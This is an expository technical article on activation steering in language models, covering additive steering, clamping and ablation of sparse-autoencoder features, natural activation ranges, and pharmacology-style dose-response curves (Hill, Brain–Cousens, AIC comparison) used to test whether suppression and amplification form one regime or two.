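# Dose-response analysis of activation steering: turning model components below and above their natural levels

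## Steering coefficients and natural activation levels

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior as it runs, without retraining it. The model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Steering edits the activations partway through the stack. A researcher finds a direction in the activations associated with a trait, such as refusing requests or writing cheerfully, and moves the activations along it. The steering coefficient, a positive or negative number, sets how far and which way they move.

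Researchers often run the same prompts at a series of negative and positive coefficients and plot the behaviour as one curve. Suppression (lowering a component below its value in the unmodified model) and amplification (raising it above that value) could be two ends of one response, as a single curve suggests, so that turning a trait down is the same operation as turning it up with the sign reversed. They could also be separate regimes with their own mechanisms and risks. Deciding between these requires specifying which "zero" is meant, because a sweep of coefficients has more than one.

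### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a vector of some thousands of numbers. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Because the stream does no computing of its own, whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer therefore reaches all the later layers in the same way as a layer's output.

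A direction in the residual stream is a fixed vector with the same number of dimensions as the activations. The projection of an activation onto that direction (its dot product with the direction's unit vector) measures how much of the direction the activation contains.

The commonest way to find a useful direction is to subtract two averages. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate the recipe with code safety. They run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones through the model, record the residual stream at one layer, and average each set to get μ₊ and μ₋. The steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋. To steer, they replace each activation h according to

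h ← h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. At α = 1 the activation moves by the full distance between the two averages, at α = −1 by the same distance the other way, and at α = 0 it stays put. The parts of h at right angles to v do not change.

The effect of a negative coefficient on such a vector depends on the examples used to compute μ₋. If those prompts express the opposite concept, a negative coefficient pushes activations towards that opposite. If they are random prompts that merely lack the concept, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues treat as an equally common choice, a negative coefficient pushes activations away from the concept towards ordinary text and, if large enough, past it.

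A difference of means needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without them. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activations out of a large stock of fixed vectors, using only a few at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The autoencoders had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. In symbols, feature i has the activation

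fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and the autoencoder rebuilds x as a constant plus the sum of fᵢ(x)dᵢ over all features, where dᵢ is the feature's own direction. The ReLU function replaces any negative number with zero. A feature of this kind is therefore either silent, at exactly zero, or active at some positive level.

### Adding, clamping and ablation

Additive steering is the update above: the same push on every token it covers. For a sparse-autoencoder feature, v is simply dᵢ.

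Clamping sets the component to a chosen value c, whatever it was before. Templeton and colleagues do this by splitting the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, overwriting one feature's value in the reconstruction, and adding the error back unchanged. Everything except the one feature cancels, which leaves

x ← x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ.

So clamping is also a kind of addition, with a coefficient that varies from token to token. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a slow-to-fast direction in text-to-speech models and compares it to a feedback controller. The correction shrinks to zero as the activation approaches the target and changes sign beyond it. Adding with a fixed coefficient has no such stopping condition, and in the paper's tests it broke down at the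 slow extreme on all three speech systems, while clamping still worked.

Ablation can remove a component by setting it to zero, which is a clamp with c = 0. Some researchers set it to its average value instead, and others project the direction out of the activation, h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length one.

These operations differ in how they affect active and silent components. Adding shifts both by the same amount, which preserves the differences between tokens. Clamping sets both to the same value, which erases those differences, and *Thinking Leakage* (2026) suggests that this may reduce coherence. Ablating to zero removes an active component and leaves a silent one unchanged, while ablating to the mean slightly raises a silent one.

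A steering method's name does not fully specify what an experiment did. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), the basic "clamp" acts only where the feature is above zero, so it does not change tokens where the feature is inactive. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, includes a clamp that acts only where the feature is below the target, so it can raise the feature's activation but never lower it.

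### One coefficient, two tokens

Suppose a feature has a natural range of 0 to 10, meaning it takes values in that range when the unmodified model processes ordinary text. Its value is 6 on one token of a prompt and 0 on another.

| Intervention | Token at 6 | Token at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Add −4 | 2 | −4 |
| Clamp to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add +10 | 16 | 10 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 5 |

Adding −4 lowers the feature to an ordinary level on the active token, but on the silent token it produces −4, a value that never occurs naturally. Adding +10 raises the feature to the top of its natural range on the silent token and to 6 above that on the active token. The same coefficient can therefore leave the feature inside its natural range on one token and outside it on the next, which a graph with the coefficient on its horizontal axis does not show.

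Clamping the feature to 5 suppresses it on the active token and amplifies it on the silent one, whereas adding a constant always pushes every token the same way. Clamping to any value above zero generally has this mixed effect, so it is a mistake to label a clamped run "amplification" without checking the feature's activation before the clamp.

Real features are inactive on almost all tokens. In the smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, fewer than 300 of about a million features are active at a time, so an average feature is active on fewer than three tokens in ten thousand. On the tokens where a feature is inactive, any negative coefficient takes it below its natural minimum, while a positive coefficient keeps it within its natural range until the coefficient exceeds the feature's natural maximum. The negative and positive halves of an additive sweep over a sparse feature are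 therefore unequal, regardless of how they affect behaviour.

### Coefficient zero, activation zero and the natural range

Under additive steering, a coefficient of zero leaves the model unchanged. An activation of zero means that the component has the value 0, which requires an intervention if the token is active. In the example, a coefficient of −6 brings the component's activation to zero on the active token, while its activation on the silent token is already zero without steering.

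Under clamping, the number on the axis is a target value, so 0 means ablation and no point on the axis represents the unmodified model. This can matter when reading published graphs. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) summarises its method as adding a constant in the direction of a feature, but refers readers for details to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where the method is clamping. A steering factor of zero leaves the model unchanged if the method is addition, but switches the feature off if it is clamping. Switching the feature off makes little difference on text where it is already inactive, but could make a real difference on questions about the topic it responds to.

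The zero point along a difference-of-means direction is partly a convention, because activations along it can be positive or negative and the researcher chooses the point to measure from. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) rescales projections so that the positive examples average +1 and the negative ones −1, which puts zero halfway between. Verdini and colleagues instead measure from the average of neutral speech, which they found was consistently not the midpoint between slow and fast. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also subtracts a reference average. Projecting a direction out without centring sets the activation along it to the raw zero of the coordinate system, which ordinary text may never produce, so the ablation can itself create an unnatural state.

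The natural range is measured from data, usually with percentiles because the largest value in a big dataset may be an outlier. Templeton and colleagues instead use the maximum and express clamps as multiples of it, so the range in their units is 0 to 1. They report that interesting changes in behaviour typically needed values outside that range. Most of their experiments use values between −10 and 10, and at around ±100 the model tends to collapse into nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspect that values outside the natural range are needed because their steering changes one feature alone, whereas several related features would be active together in ordinary text.

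One of their cases shows why the three reference points need to be kept separate. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to errors in computer code. When the researchers clamped it to 3 times its maximum on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on a program with a misspelled variable, the model predicted the output that the program would have given without the mistake. The feature was active on the faulty program, so the negative clamp both removed that activation and pushed the feature below zero, to a value the encoder can never produce. Removing the activation might be enough to make the model overlook the bug, or the negative value might be what causes it. Only clamping the feature to zero on the same program would show which explanation is right.

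The floor at zero may not be a fact about the language model, because it comes from the autoencoder's ReLU. The model's later layers receive the residual stream with no ReLU applied to that feature's direction. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that autoencoders of the usual designs discard half of each axis and split pairs such as male and female into separate features. The paper's own design keeps negative values, and one of its features is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". If a ReLU feature has an opposite like this, pushing it below zero may produce a state that is common in the model and that the autoencoder represents with another feature, but if it has none, the push produces an unfamiliar state. The floor is good evidence that the autoencoder has not needed negative values of the feature, but it doesn't establish that the model can't use them.

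The natural range is also limited because it describes only one of an activation's thousands of components. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely moves activations outside the set of states that the model can reach from any text. The proof concerns exact matches, so it doesn't establish how far outside that set weak steering moves an activation, or whether this causes problems. Still, staying between the 1st and 99th percentiles along one direction doesn't guarantee that the activation as a whole is normal.

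### What one unit of coefficient means

Sweeps are also hard to compare because α has no standard unit. *Steering Awareness* (2025) computes each vector as a difference of averages and doesn't rescale it, so the same α is a bigger push for one concept than for another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scales each vector so that α = 1 equals the distance between the two class averages. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing* uses percentiles of naturally occurring projections, which comes closest to what a question about natural ranges requires.

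Even steering vectors of equal length are not equal doses at different layers, because the size of the residual stream varies across layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying α by the average length of the steering vectors at a layer and dividing by the typical size of the residual stream there. For example, a push of length 8 is 20% of a residual stream of size 40 but 4% of one of size 200. The correction makes layers easier to compare, but it does not account for the natural range of activation. A push that is small relative to the whole activation can still be far larger than the normal variation along its direction.

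### Where a change of regime could lie

The response to steering could change in kind at coefficient zero, at the edges of the natural range, at both or at neither. A change at zero would mean that lowering a component involves different mechanisms from raising it, even by amounts that ordinary text produces all the time. A change at the edges would mean that how far a component is moved matters more than the direction, so modest suppression and modest amplification would work similarly and problems would start only when either went too far. A single smooth curve through all these points would support the view that steering adjusts a component continuously, like a dial.

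Difference-of-means directions are better than ReLU features for testing whether a dose-response curve bends at coefficient zero or at the edge of the natural range. Suppose the activation along one such direction naturally ranges from −10 to 10 and is 3 on some token. With a steering vector of length one, the activation stays at 3 at coefficient zero, reaches the upper edge at coefficient 7, and reaches the lower edge at −13, so a kink at zero is easy to distinguish from a kink at either edge. When a ReLU feature is inactive on a token, coefficient zero and the lower edge are the same point, so a kink there could have either explanation. Averaging over tokens also makes a kink at the edge harder to see. Each token crosses the edge at its own coefficient, so a sharp break on every token can appear as a gentle bend in the published curve.

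## Dose-response curves, therapeutic windows and how to fit them

A researcher has to fit curves to the points in a steering sweep and compare the fits to tell a real bend from noise. Pharmacologists have standard curves for how a response changes with the dose of a drug. These curves only partly apply to steering, because steering coefficients, unlike drug doses, can be negative.

### The Hill equation and the four-parameter curve

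The most familiar dose-response curve comes from a simple account of binding. Mirams (2025), in *Using mathematical models of heart cells*, derives it for drugs that block ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms enter and leave heart cells. Suppose that n drug molecules have to bind to a channel to block it. Channels then become blocked at a rate proportional to the number still unblocked times xⁿ, where x is the drug's concentration, and they become free again at a rate proportional to the number blocked. When the two rates balance, the ratio of blocked to unblocked channels is (x/EC50)ⁿ, so the blocked fraction is

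E(x) = xⁿ / (xⁿ + EC50ⁿ).

This is the Hill equation. EC50, the midpoint, is the dose that blocks half of the channels. Pharmacologists usually write IC50 when the effect is an inhibition. The Hill coefficient n sets the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the effect takes an 81-fold increase in dose when n = 1, but only a threefold increase when n = 4.

Measured responses rarely run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so the general version has two more parameters:

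E(x) = B + (M − B) · xⁿ / (xⁿ + EC50ⁿ)

Here B is the baseline, the response at dose zero, and M is the maximum, which the response approaches at high doses. EC50 is now the dose at which the response is halfway between B and M. If M is lower than B, the curve falls. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* (Ritz, Baty and colleagues, 2015) describes curves of this family as by far the most used. The estimates of all four parameters depend on which doses are tested. If a sweep stops before the response levels off, M is a guess, and so is EC50, which depends on M.

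Ritz and colleagues define dose as a non-negative quantity, and the formula needs it to be one: xⁿ has no real value for most n when x is negative. For a signed coefficient, the natural replacement is a logistic curve in α itself,

E(α) = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(α − m))),

where L and U are the limits at very negative and very positive coefficients, m is the midpoint and k the steepness. In the Hill version, the untreated state is always at one end of the curve. In the signed version, the unmodified model can be anywhere along it, including close to the top.

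### Potency, efficacy and the steerability slope

A drug is potent if a small dose produces its effect, and efficacious if the effect can become large. On a fitted curve, potency corresponds to EC50 and efficacy to the distance from B to M. A drug can have one without the other. *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters* (Buchwald, 2019) gives the example of prenalterol, which acts on the same receptors as adrenaline but can't activate them fully even when it occupies all of them, so raising the dose does not make up for the difference.

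The midpoint depends on the drug, the cell and the experimental conditions. In rats, adrenaline produces half of its maximum effect on the heart's contraction when it occupies just 1% to 3% of the receptors, because the cell amplifies the signal. *Affinity vs. potency and their constants Kd and Ki* (2026), a note from Brazil's pharmacology society (SBFTE), warns that IC50 values also change with experimental conditions, such as how much of a competing substance is present. A steering midpoint similarly depends on the vector, the layer, the prompts and the scoring method.

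Steering papers more often summarise a sweep with a straight line. The usual version comes from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), in which Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered two chat models on 40 datasets of two-option questions. They used seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. At each multiplier, they subtracted the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the trait. The steerability slope is the slope of the least-squares line through the seven average logit differences. A slope of 1 means each extra unit of multiplier raises the logit difference by 1, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses slopes of the same kind.

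Tan and colleagues used logit differences rather than probabilities because they expected logit differences to be closer to linear in the activations. If the two answers' probabilities add up to one, the probability of the trait answer is a logistic function of the logit difference. Fitting a straight line to the logit difference is therefore the same as fitting the signed logistic curve above to the probability, with L = 0 and U = 1. The steerability slope is that curve's steepness, k. The curve's midpoint depends on both the slope and the intercept of the line, so the slope alone doesn't determine it.

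Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, objects that a slope over a narrow range of multipliers doesn't show whether the attainable effect has changed or the dose needed to attain it has. For example, on a Hill curve with n = 1 and a baseline of zero, halving the maximum and doubling the midpoint both halve the initial slope, so a researcher can't tell from the slope alone whether a vector has a smaller maximum effect or is less potent.

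The steerability slope is even less suitable for comparing suppression with amplification, because the least-squares line averages the two sides and hides any difference between them. Suppose one vector raises the logit difference by 2 per unit at positive multipliers and has no effect at negative ones, while another changes it by 1 per unit on both sides. On the grid from −1.5 to 1.5, both have a slope of exactly 1.

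Averaging over prompts loses information too. In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. The average curve can therefore be nearly flat even when the vector has strong effects, because steep rises on some prompts cancel out steep falls on others.

### Agonists, neutral antagonists and inverse agonists

Pharmacologists have a vocabulary for drugs that turn a receptor up or down, and it starts from the fact that some receptors are active with nothing bound to them. This is constitutive activity, or activity at rest. In Buchwald's model, if the cell does not amplify the signal, the response is

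E(x) = (ε·x + ε₀·K) / (x + K),

where K is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the receptors, ε₀ is the fraction of unoccupied receptors that are active, and ε is the fraction of occupied receptors that are active. The response is a weighted average of ε₀ and ε, and it moves from ε₀ to ε as the drug fills the receptors.

An agonist has ε above ε₀, so it raises activity. An inverse agonist has ε below ε₀, so it lowers activity. A neutral antagonist has ε equal to ε₀, so it changes nothing on its own, but it takes up receptors that an agonist would otherwise activate. In Buchwald's illustration ε₀ is 0.3, so a full agonist (ε = 1) can raise activity from 0.3 to 1, and a drug with ε = 0 can lower it from 0.3 to 0. If ε₀ were 0, the second drug would be a neutral antagonist, and no drug could be an inverse agonist, because a fraction of receptors can't be negative.

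So the same drug can look different in different tissues. Naloxone and naltrexone block opioids. According to *Analgesic tone conferred by constitutively active mu opioid receptors*, they also lower the mu opioid receptor's resting activity, while a close relative, 6β-naltrexol, has little effect on it. This activity is so low that several research groups had to raise it artificially to study it, for instance by using cells with extra receptors. *Binding affinities for histamine receptors 1 to 4* reports that many histamine drugs classed as antagonists may likewise act as inverse agonists in tests where the receptor has measurable resting activity.

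Amplifying a component is like giving an agonist. Clamping a sparse-autoencoder feature to zero is like giving a neutral antagonist, since it has an effect only where the prompt has activated the feature. Pushing a component below its resting level is like giving an inverse agonist.

A pharmacologist can distinguish an inverse agonist from a neutral antagonist by giving the drug without an agonist present. The equivalent test in activation steering is to apply a negative coefficient to prompts that leave the component inactive. For the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, this would mean repeating the clamp at −5 times its maximum activation on a program with no errors. If the model's output changed, removing the feature's activation could not be the cause, because the feature was already inactive.

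Some null results for suppression occur because the model never shows the trait on the prompts tested. The trait cannot become less frequent, so a sweep on those prompts will show no behavioral effect even if the negative coefficient changes the activations a great deal.

The mapping fails in several places, though. Pharmacologists sometimes assign inverse agonists a negative efficacy (between −1 and 0 in *How New Developments in Pharmacology Receptor Theory Are Changing*), but the dose remains positive. Increasing and decreasing a receptor's activity usually takes two different drugs, each with its own midpoint and maximum, so pharmacologists wouldn't expect the two curves to match. Steering uses the same vector in both directions, which makes a match plausible but not guaranteed.

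A steering coefficient also differs from a drug concentration. A drug's effect levels off when it has filled the receptors, but doubling α always doubles the displacement in the residual stream, so any levelling off has to come from later layers or from the scoring. Similarly, a receptor's activity can't fall below zero, while a researcher can make a component of the residual stream as negative as they like. The fitted parameters also lose their physical meaning. In Mirams's derivation, n is a number of molecules, but a fitted n of 3 in a steering sweep only describes how steep the curve is. Taimeskhanov and colleagues have derived a response curve for steering, but they derived it from a simplified language model rather than from a process like binding.

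### The therapeutic index and the usable window

The therapeutic index of a drug is TD50/ED50, the dose that harms half the subjects divided by the dose that works for half of them. A high index means the helpful and harmful doses are far apart.

Suppose a steering vector produces its target trait in a share x²/(x² + 4²) of outputs at dose x, and turns a share x⁴/(x⁴ + 10⁴) of outputs into nonsense. ED50 is 4 and TD50 is 10, so the therapeutic index, TD50/ED50, is 2.5. If the trait and the nonsense occur independently, the share of outputs that show the trait and still make sense is the first share times one minus the second.

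| Dose | Trait | Breakdown | Trait without breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The trait and the breakdown both keep rising as the dose increases, but the usable effect peaks at about 0.62, near a dose of 6.4, and then declines. A researcher who marks broken outputs as "trait absent" would plot only the last column and might conclude that strong steering reverses the trait. Some published steering sweeps do rise and then fall. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which moderate steering changed behaviour and left the model's capabilities intact, while stronger steering increasingly degraded performance.

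The last column assumes that showing the trait and breaking down are independent. At dose 8, where 80% of outputs show the trait and 29% break down, the usable share could be as low as 51% if every broken output also shows the trait, or as high as 71% if the outputs without the trait break down first. The researcher has to score the same outputs for both trait and coherence, because the usable share can't be calculated from two separate averages.

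An index of 2.5 compares only midpoints, so it can make the safety margin look wider than it is. Ritz and colleagues describe a more general ratio that compares doses at any two response levels, such as 10% and 90%. In the example, breakdown reaches 10% at a dose of about 5.8, but the trait doesn't reach 90% until dose 12, so no dose achieves 90% on the trait while keeping breakdown below 10%. The usable window is a more direct measure. If the trait must appear in at least half of outputs and breakdown in no more than a tenth, the window runs from 4 to 5.8.

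A ratio or a window also covers only the harm that researchers measured. In heart-safety screening, companies long relied on a safety margin that compared a drug's concentration in patients with its IC50 for a single ion channel. Mirams reports that simulations combining the drug's effects on three channels predicted dangerous heart rhythms better than this margin did. Measuring only coherence in steering has a similar limitation, since a model can write fluent text and still have lost some of its factual knowledge.

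### Hormesis

In the invented example, the share of outputs with the trait, among those that still make sense, keeps rising with dose, from 0.50 at dose 4 to 0.90 at dose 12. This differs from hormesis, in which low and high doses of the same substance produce opposite responses. Some herbicides, for example, stimulate plants at low doses and harm them at high ones.

A common model of hormesis, by Brain and Cousens, adds one term to the ordinary curve:

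E(x) = L + (B − L + f·x) / (1 + (x/e)ᵇ)

B is again the response at dose zero, L is the limit at very high doses, and b sets the steepness of the decline. The new term f·x makes the response rise before it falls. With f = 0, the formula becomes a four-parameter curve with e as its midpoint. For example, suppose B = 1, L = 0, e = 10, b = 4 and f = 0.1. The response rises from 1 at dose zero to 1.41 at dose 5, returns to 1 at dose 10 and drops to 0.18 at dose 20. It reaches half of its starting value at about dose 14, so e is no longer the midpoint when f is above zero.

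*Modeling Biphasic, Non-Sigmoidal Dose-Response Relationships* (Abbaraju, Robinson and Weiser, 2023) fitted this equation to biochemical data and applied the standard check for hormesis, which is that the 95% confidence interval for f must exclude zero. The data covered the same range of doses at five concentrations of the responding substance. At the lowest concentration, the interval included zero and the curve looked like an ordinary sigmoid, while at higher concentrations the response rose and then fell. Whether a response is hormetic can therefore depend on the conditions as well as on the active substance.

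Scientists were slow to accept hormesis. *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies* reports that critics attributed it to outliers, especially when only one dose showed the increase, and recommends testing for hormesis on the whole curve. The same caution applies to a steering sweep in which a single coefficient stands out.

A good Brain–Cousens fit shows that a trait rises and then falls with dose, but not why. The last column of the table above also rises and falls, so with enough data f would come out above zero there too. To separate hormesis from breakdown, the researcher can fit the trait among coherent outputs only and check whether it still rises and then falls. However, few outputs may stay coherent at a high dose, and those may be the ones that steering affected least. Pinto, who discards incoherent outputs before fitting, began with 200 prompts per experiment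 and had only 8 left to compare at one dose.

### How headroom imitates asymmetry

A response can look lopsided just because the rate has more room to move in one direction than the other. Suppose a model shows a trait on 67% of prompts without steering, so its log-odds are ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.71. With a steerability slope of 1, coefficients of +1.5 and −1.5, the outermost multipliers in Tan and colleagues' grid, would raise and lower the log-odds by 1.5. The rate would rise to about 90% or fall to about 31%. Amplification would therefore add 23 percentage points and suppression would remove 36, even though both change the log-odds by the same amount.

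The starting rate determines whether amplification or suppression looks stronger. From a base of 5%, the same shifts give about 19% and 1%, so amplification adds 14 points and suppression removes 4. From a base of 67%, amplification can add at most 33 points. Two traits with identical response curves could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which direction is stronger.

Log-odds remove this distortion, but they are also a choice of scale. If a vector could raise a rate of 67% to 90% or lower it to 44%, the two changes would be equal in percentage points but not in log-odds (1.5 up and about 0.95 down). Log-odds are easiest to justify for two-option questions, where they can be computed directly from the model's own logits. They are harder to justify when another model grades essays from 1 to 10, because grades stop at 10 and we don't know how much higher an essay might have scored.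 Log-odds are infinite at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so counts of yes and no need a binomial fit, which uses the counts directly instead of converting each rate.

### A test for two regimes

With these tools, the question of one regime or two becomes a comparison between fitted curves. The two-regime model treats each side as a separate dose-response curve in |α|, the size of the coefficient, and makes both start from the same baseline B:

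for α > 0: E = B + (U − B) · |α|ⁿ / (|α|ⁿ + mⁿ)

for α < 0: E = B − (B − L) · |α|^q / (|α|^q + r^q)

The two sides share a baseline because both begin at the same unmodified model. Amplification has its own limit U, midpoint m and steepness n, and suppression has the corresponding L, r and q, so with the baseline there are seven parameters. The one-regime alternative is the signed logistic curve, which has four. It allows for an unmodified model that is already near the top or bottom of its range, so headroom alone doesn't count as evidence of a second regime. A researcher fits both curves to the same data on the same scale.

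Seven parameters will nearly always fit more closely than four, so the comparison has to charge for them. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this:

AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The model with the lower AIC is preferable. If the log-likelihood were −420 for the single curve and −415 for the pair, the AICs would be 848 and 844, a modest advantage for two regimes. The pair's three extra parameters add 6 points to its AIC, so the single curve would be preferable if the pair improved the log-likelihood by less than 3.

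The result can depend on the formulas. A Hill curve with a steepness above 1 is flat at dose zero, so joining two there creates a level stretch that a signed logistic can't reproduce, and AIC might favour the pair for that reason alone. A fairer comparison includes a third model, with separate limits for the two sides but a shared midpoint and steepness. Two regimes are convincing only if the full seven-parameter version beats both alternatives. In Pinto's results, the four-parameter logistic had the best AIC in only one of five experiments, and the estimated shift between midpoints varied by up to a factor of three between curve shapes, although its sign did not change.

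Each side also needs enough doses. Pinto fits a curve only if the sweep has at least five doses, spans at least a fourfold range and includes doses on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of 25 pairs of sweeps from an earlier study's data met this standard. Applying the rule separately to suppression and amplification would require doses such as ±1, ±2, ±4, ±8 and ±16, plus zero. The grid used for the steerability slope has three positive multipliers over a threefold range, which is enough to fit a line but not to locate a midpoint.

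The standard methods that Ritz and colleagues describe assume independent responses, but steering sweeps normally reuse the same prompts at every coefficient. Treating 200 prompts at 11 coefficients as 2,200 independent observations would exaggerate the evidence for the preferred dose-response model. To correct for this, Pinto resamples whole prompts, keeping each prompt's responses at all doses together, and refits the curves 10,000 times.

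Coherence needs its own curves, fitted in the same way on each side. If the researcher ignores it, broken text can distort the trait curve. In one of Pinto's experiments, the fitted midpoint was beyond the dose at which coherence collapsed. Coherence can also differ between the sides when the trait does not. For example, a vector might shift a trait along one smooth curve from −8 to +8, while the text becomes incoherent at −6 on one side and only at +12 on the other. The trait would then have a single regime, but the two sides would differ importantly in risk. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control because they show how much damage comes from the size of the push alone.

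Even when the test clearly favors two regimes, the result needs checking against the natural range, because |α| measures distance from the unmodified activation, which may not be in the middle of that range. In the previous section's example, the activation reaches the edges of its range at coefficients of 7 and −13. If the component produced half of its full effect at either edge, the fitted midpoints would be 7 and 13, and the test would indicate two regimes even though the component responds identically at both edges. Dividing |α| on each side by the distance to that side's edge would put both midpoints at 1.

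## A theory of steering strength tested on eleven language models

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the shape of steering response curves rather than only fitting curves to data. They derive the shape from a simplified language model that they solve exactly, then look for the same curves in eleven real models. One formula covers both negative and positive coefficients, which gives a definite mechanism for the idea of a single response curve.

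### The simplified model

The theory assigns each token in the vocabulary to exactly one concept. The paper's small example has nine tokens in three concepts: lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. A context, meaning the text so far, contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may come from any. Token z follows contexts of its own concept with probability a(z) and all other contexts with a lower probability b(z). For example, "a" is more likely after "bca" than after "BCA".

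The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives every token a logit. It has no attention and no stack of layers. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The theory assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. A model this simple can come very close to perfect training. The researchers trained one to a loss of about 1.3318, and the theoretical minimum is about 1.3317.

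The steering vector v is the difference between the mean activations on some contexts of the target concept and on an equal number of contexts outside it.

### Why steering multiplies probabilities

Logits in this model are a linear function of h. Adding αv to h therefore adds α times a difference of average logits, taken between the target contexts and the comparison contexts. Under perfect training, a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the softmax cancels such constants. What remains is an addition of αM(z) to the logit of token z, where

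M(z) = (average of ln p(z | c) over target contexts) − (average of ln p(z | c) over comparison contexts).

M(z) compares one token's probability across two sets of contexts. The paper calls it the token's log-odds, but it is not the log-odds of a rate. If M(z) = 2, the token is typically e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable after a target context as after a comparison context.

Adding αM(z) to a logit multiplies the token's probability by exp(αM(z)) before the softmax rescales everything to add up to one:

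p(z; α) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′)).

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Differentiating with respect to α gives

dp(z; α)/dα = p(z; α) · (M(z) − M̄(α)),

where M̄(α) is the average of M over the steered model's own next-token probabilities. A token's probability rises while its M is above this average and falls once the average has overtaken it. The average never stops rising with α, because its derivative is the variance of M, which is positive unless all tokens have the same M.

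As an illustration, suppose three tokens have unsteered probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and M values of 2, 1 and −1. The formula assumes perfect training, but it doesn't require each token to have only two possible probabilities. At α = 1, steering multiplies the probabilities by e², e and 1/e, which gives 1.48, 0.82 and 0.18. Dividing each result by their sum, 2.48, gives the row for α = 1 below.

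| α | Token A (M = 2) | Token B (M = 1) | Token C (M = −1) | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | −0.80 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.82 |

Token B starts above the average, so its probability rises at first as α increases. It peaks at about 0.37 near α = 0.54, where the average reaches 1, and then falls because token A is growing faster. At α = −1, the same formula raises token C's probability, lowers token B's and reduces token A's to nearly zero.

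### Tokens, concepts and cost

The theorem on token probabilities generalises the table. As α increases, tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability, tokens with the lowest M keep losing it, and every other token rises to a single peak and then declines. All tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than any token inside it, because M is positive for every target token and zero or negative for every other token, so the rising average passes the M values of the non-target tokens first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there should be a "sweet spot", a range of α in which the target's tokens are gaining probability but a few tokens do not yet dominate.

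For a whole concept, let F(α) be the summed probability of its tokens. The log-odds of F change at a rate that depends on two averages:

d/dα ln(F / (1 − F)) = (average M inside the concept) − (average M outside it),

with both averages taken over the steered probabilities. For the target concept the right-hand side is always positive, so F climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, which the paper writes with the function tanh, a rescaled logistic. In the example, tokens A and B together make up the target concept. Their joint probability goes 0.09, 0.50, 0.77, 0.93 and 0.995 down the table, and it keeps rising after token B has begun to fall.

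The rate at which the log-odds change varies with α, so the curve is not exactly logistic. At very negative α, token B is nearly all that remains of the target concept, and its M is 2 units higher than token C's. At very positive α, token A dominates, and its M is 3 units higher than token C's. The log-odds therefore change by 2 per unit of α at the far left and by 3 at the far right. In the test for two regimes, separate curves for suppression and amplification could therefore fit better than a single logistic curve, given enough data, even though the same mechanism operates on both sides of zero.

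*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) independently derives a constant shift in a concept's log-odds per unit of coefficient, so the concept's probability follows an exact logistic curve. The derivation assumes that concepts have roughly perpendicular directions in the activations. One way to tell the two accounts apart would be to compare the steepness of the two halves of a sweep on a log-odds scale.

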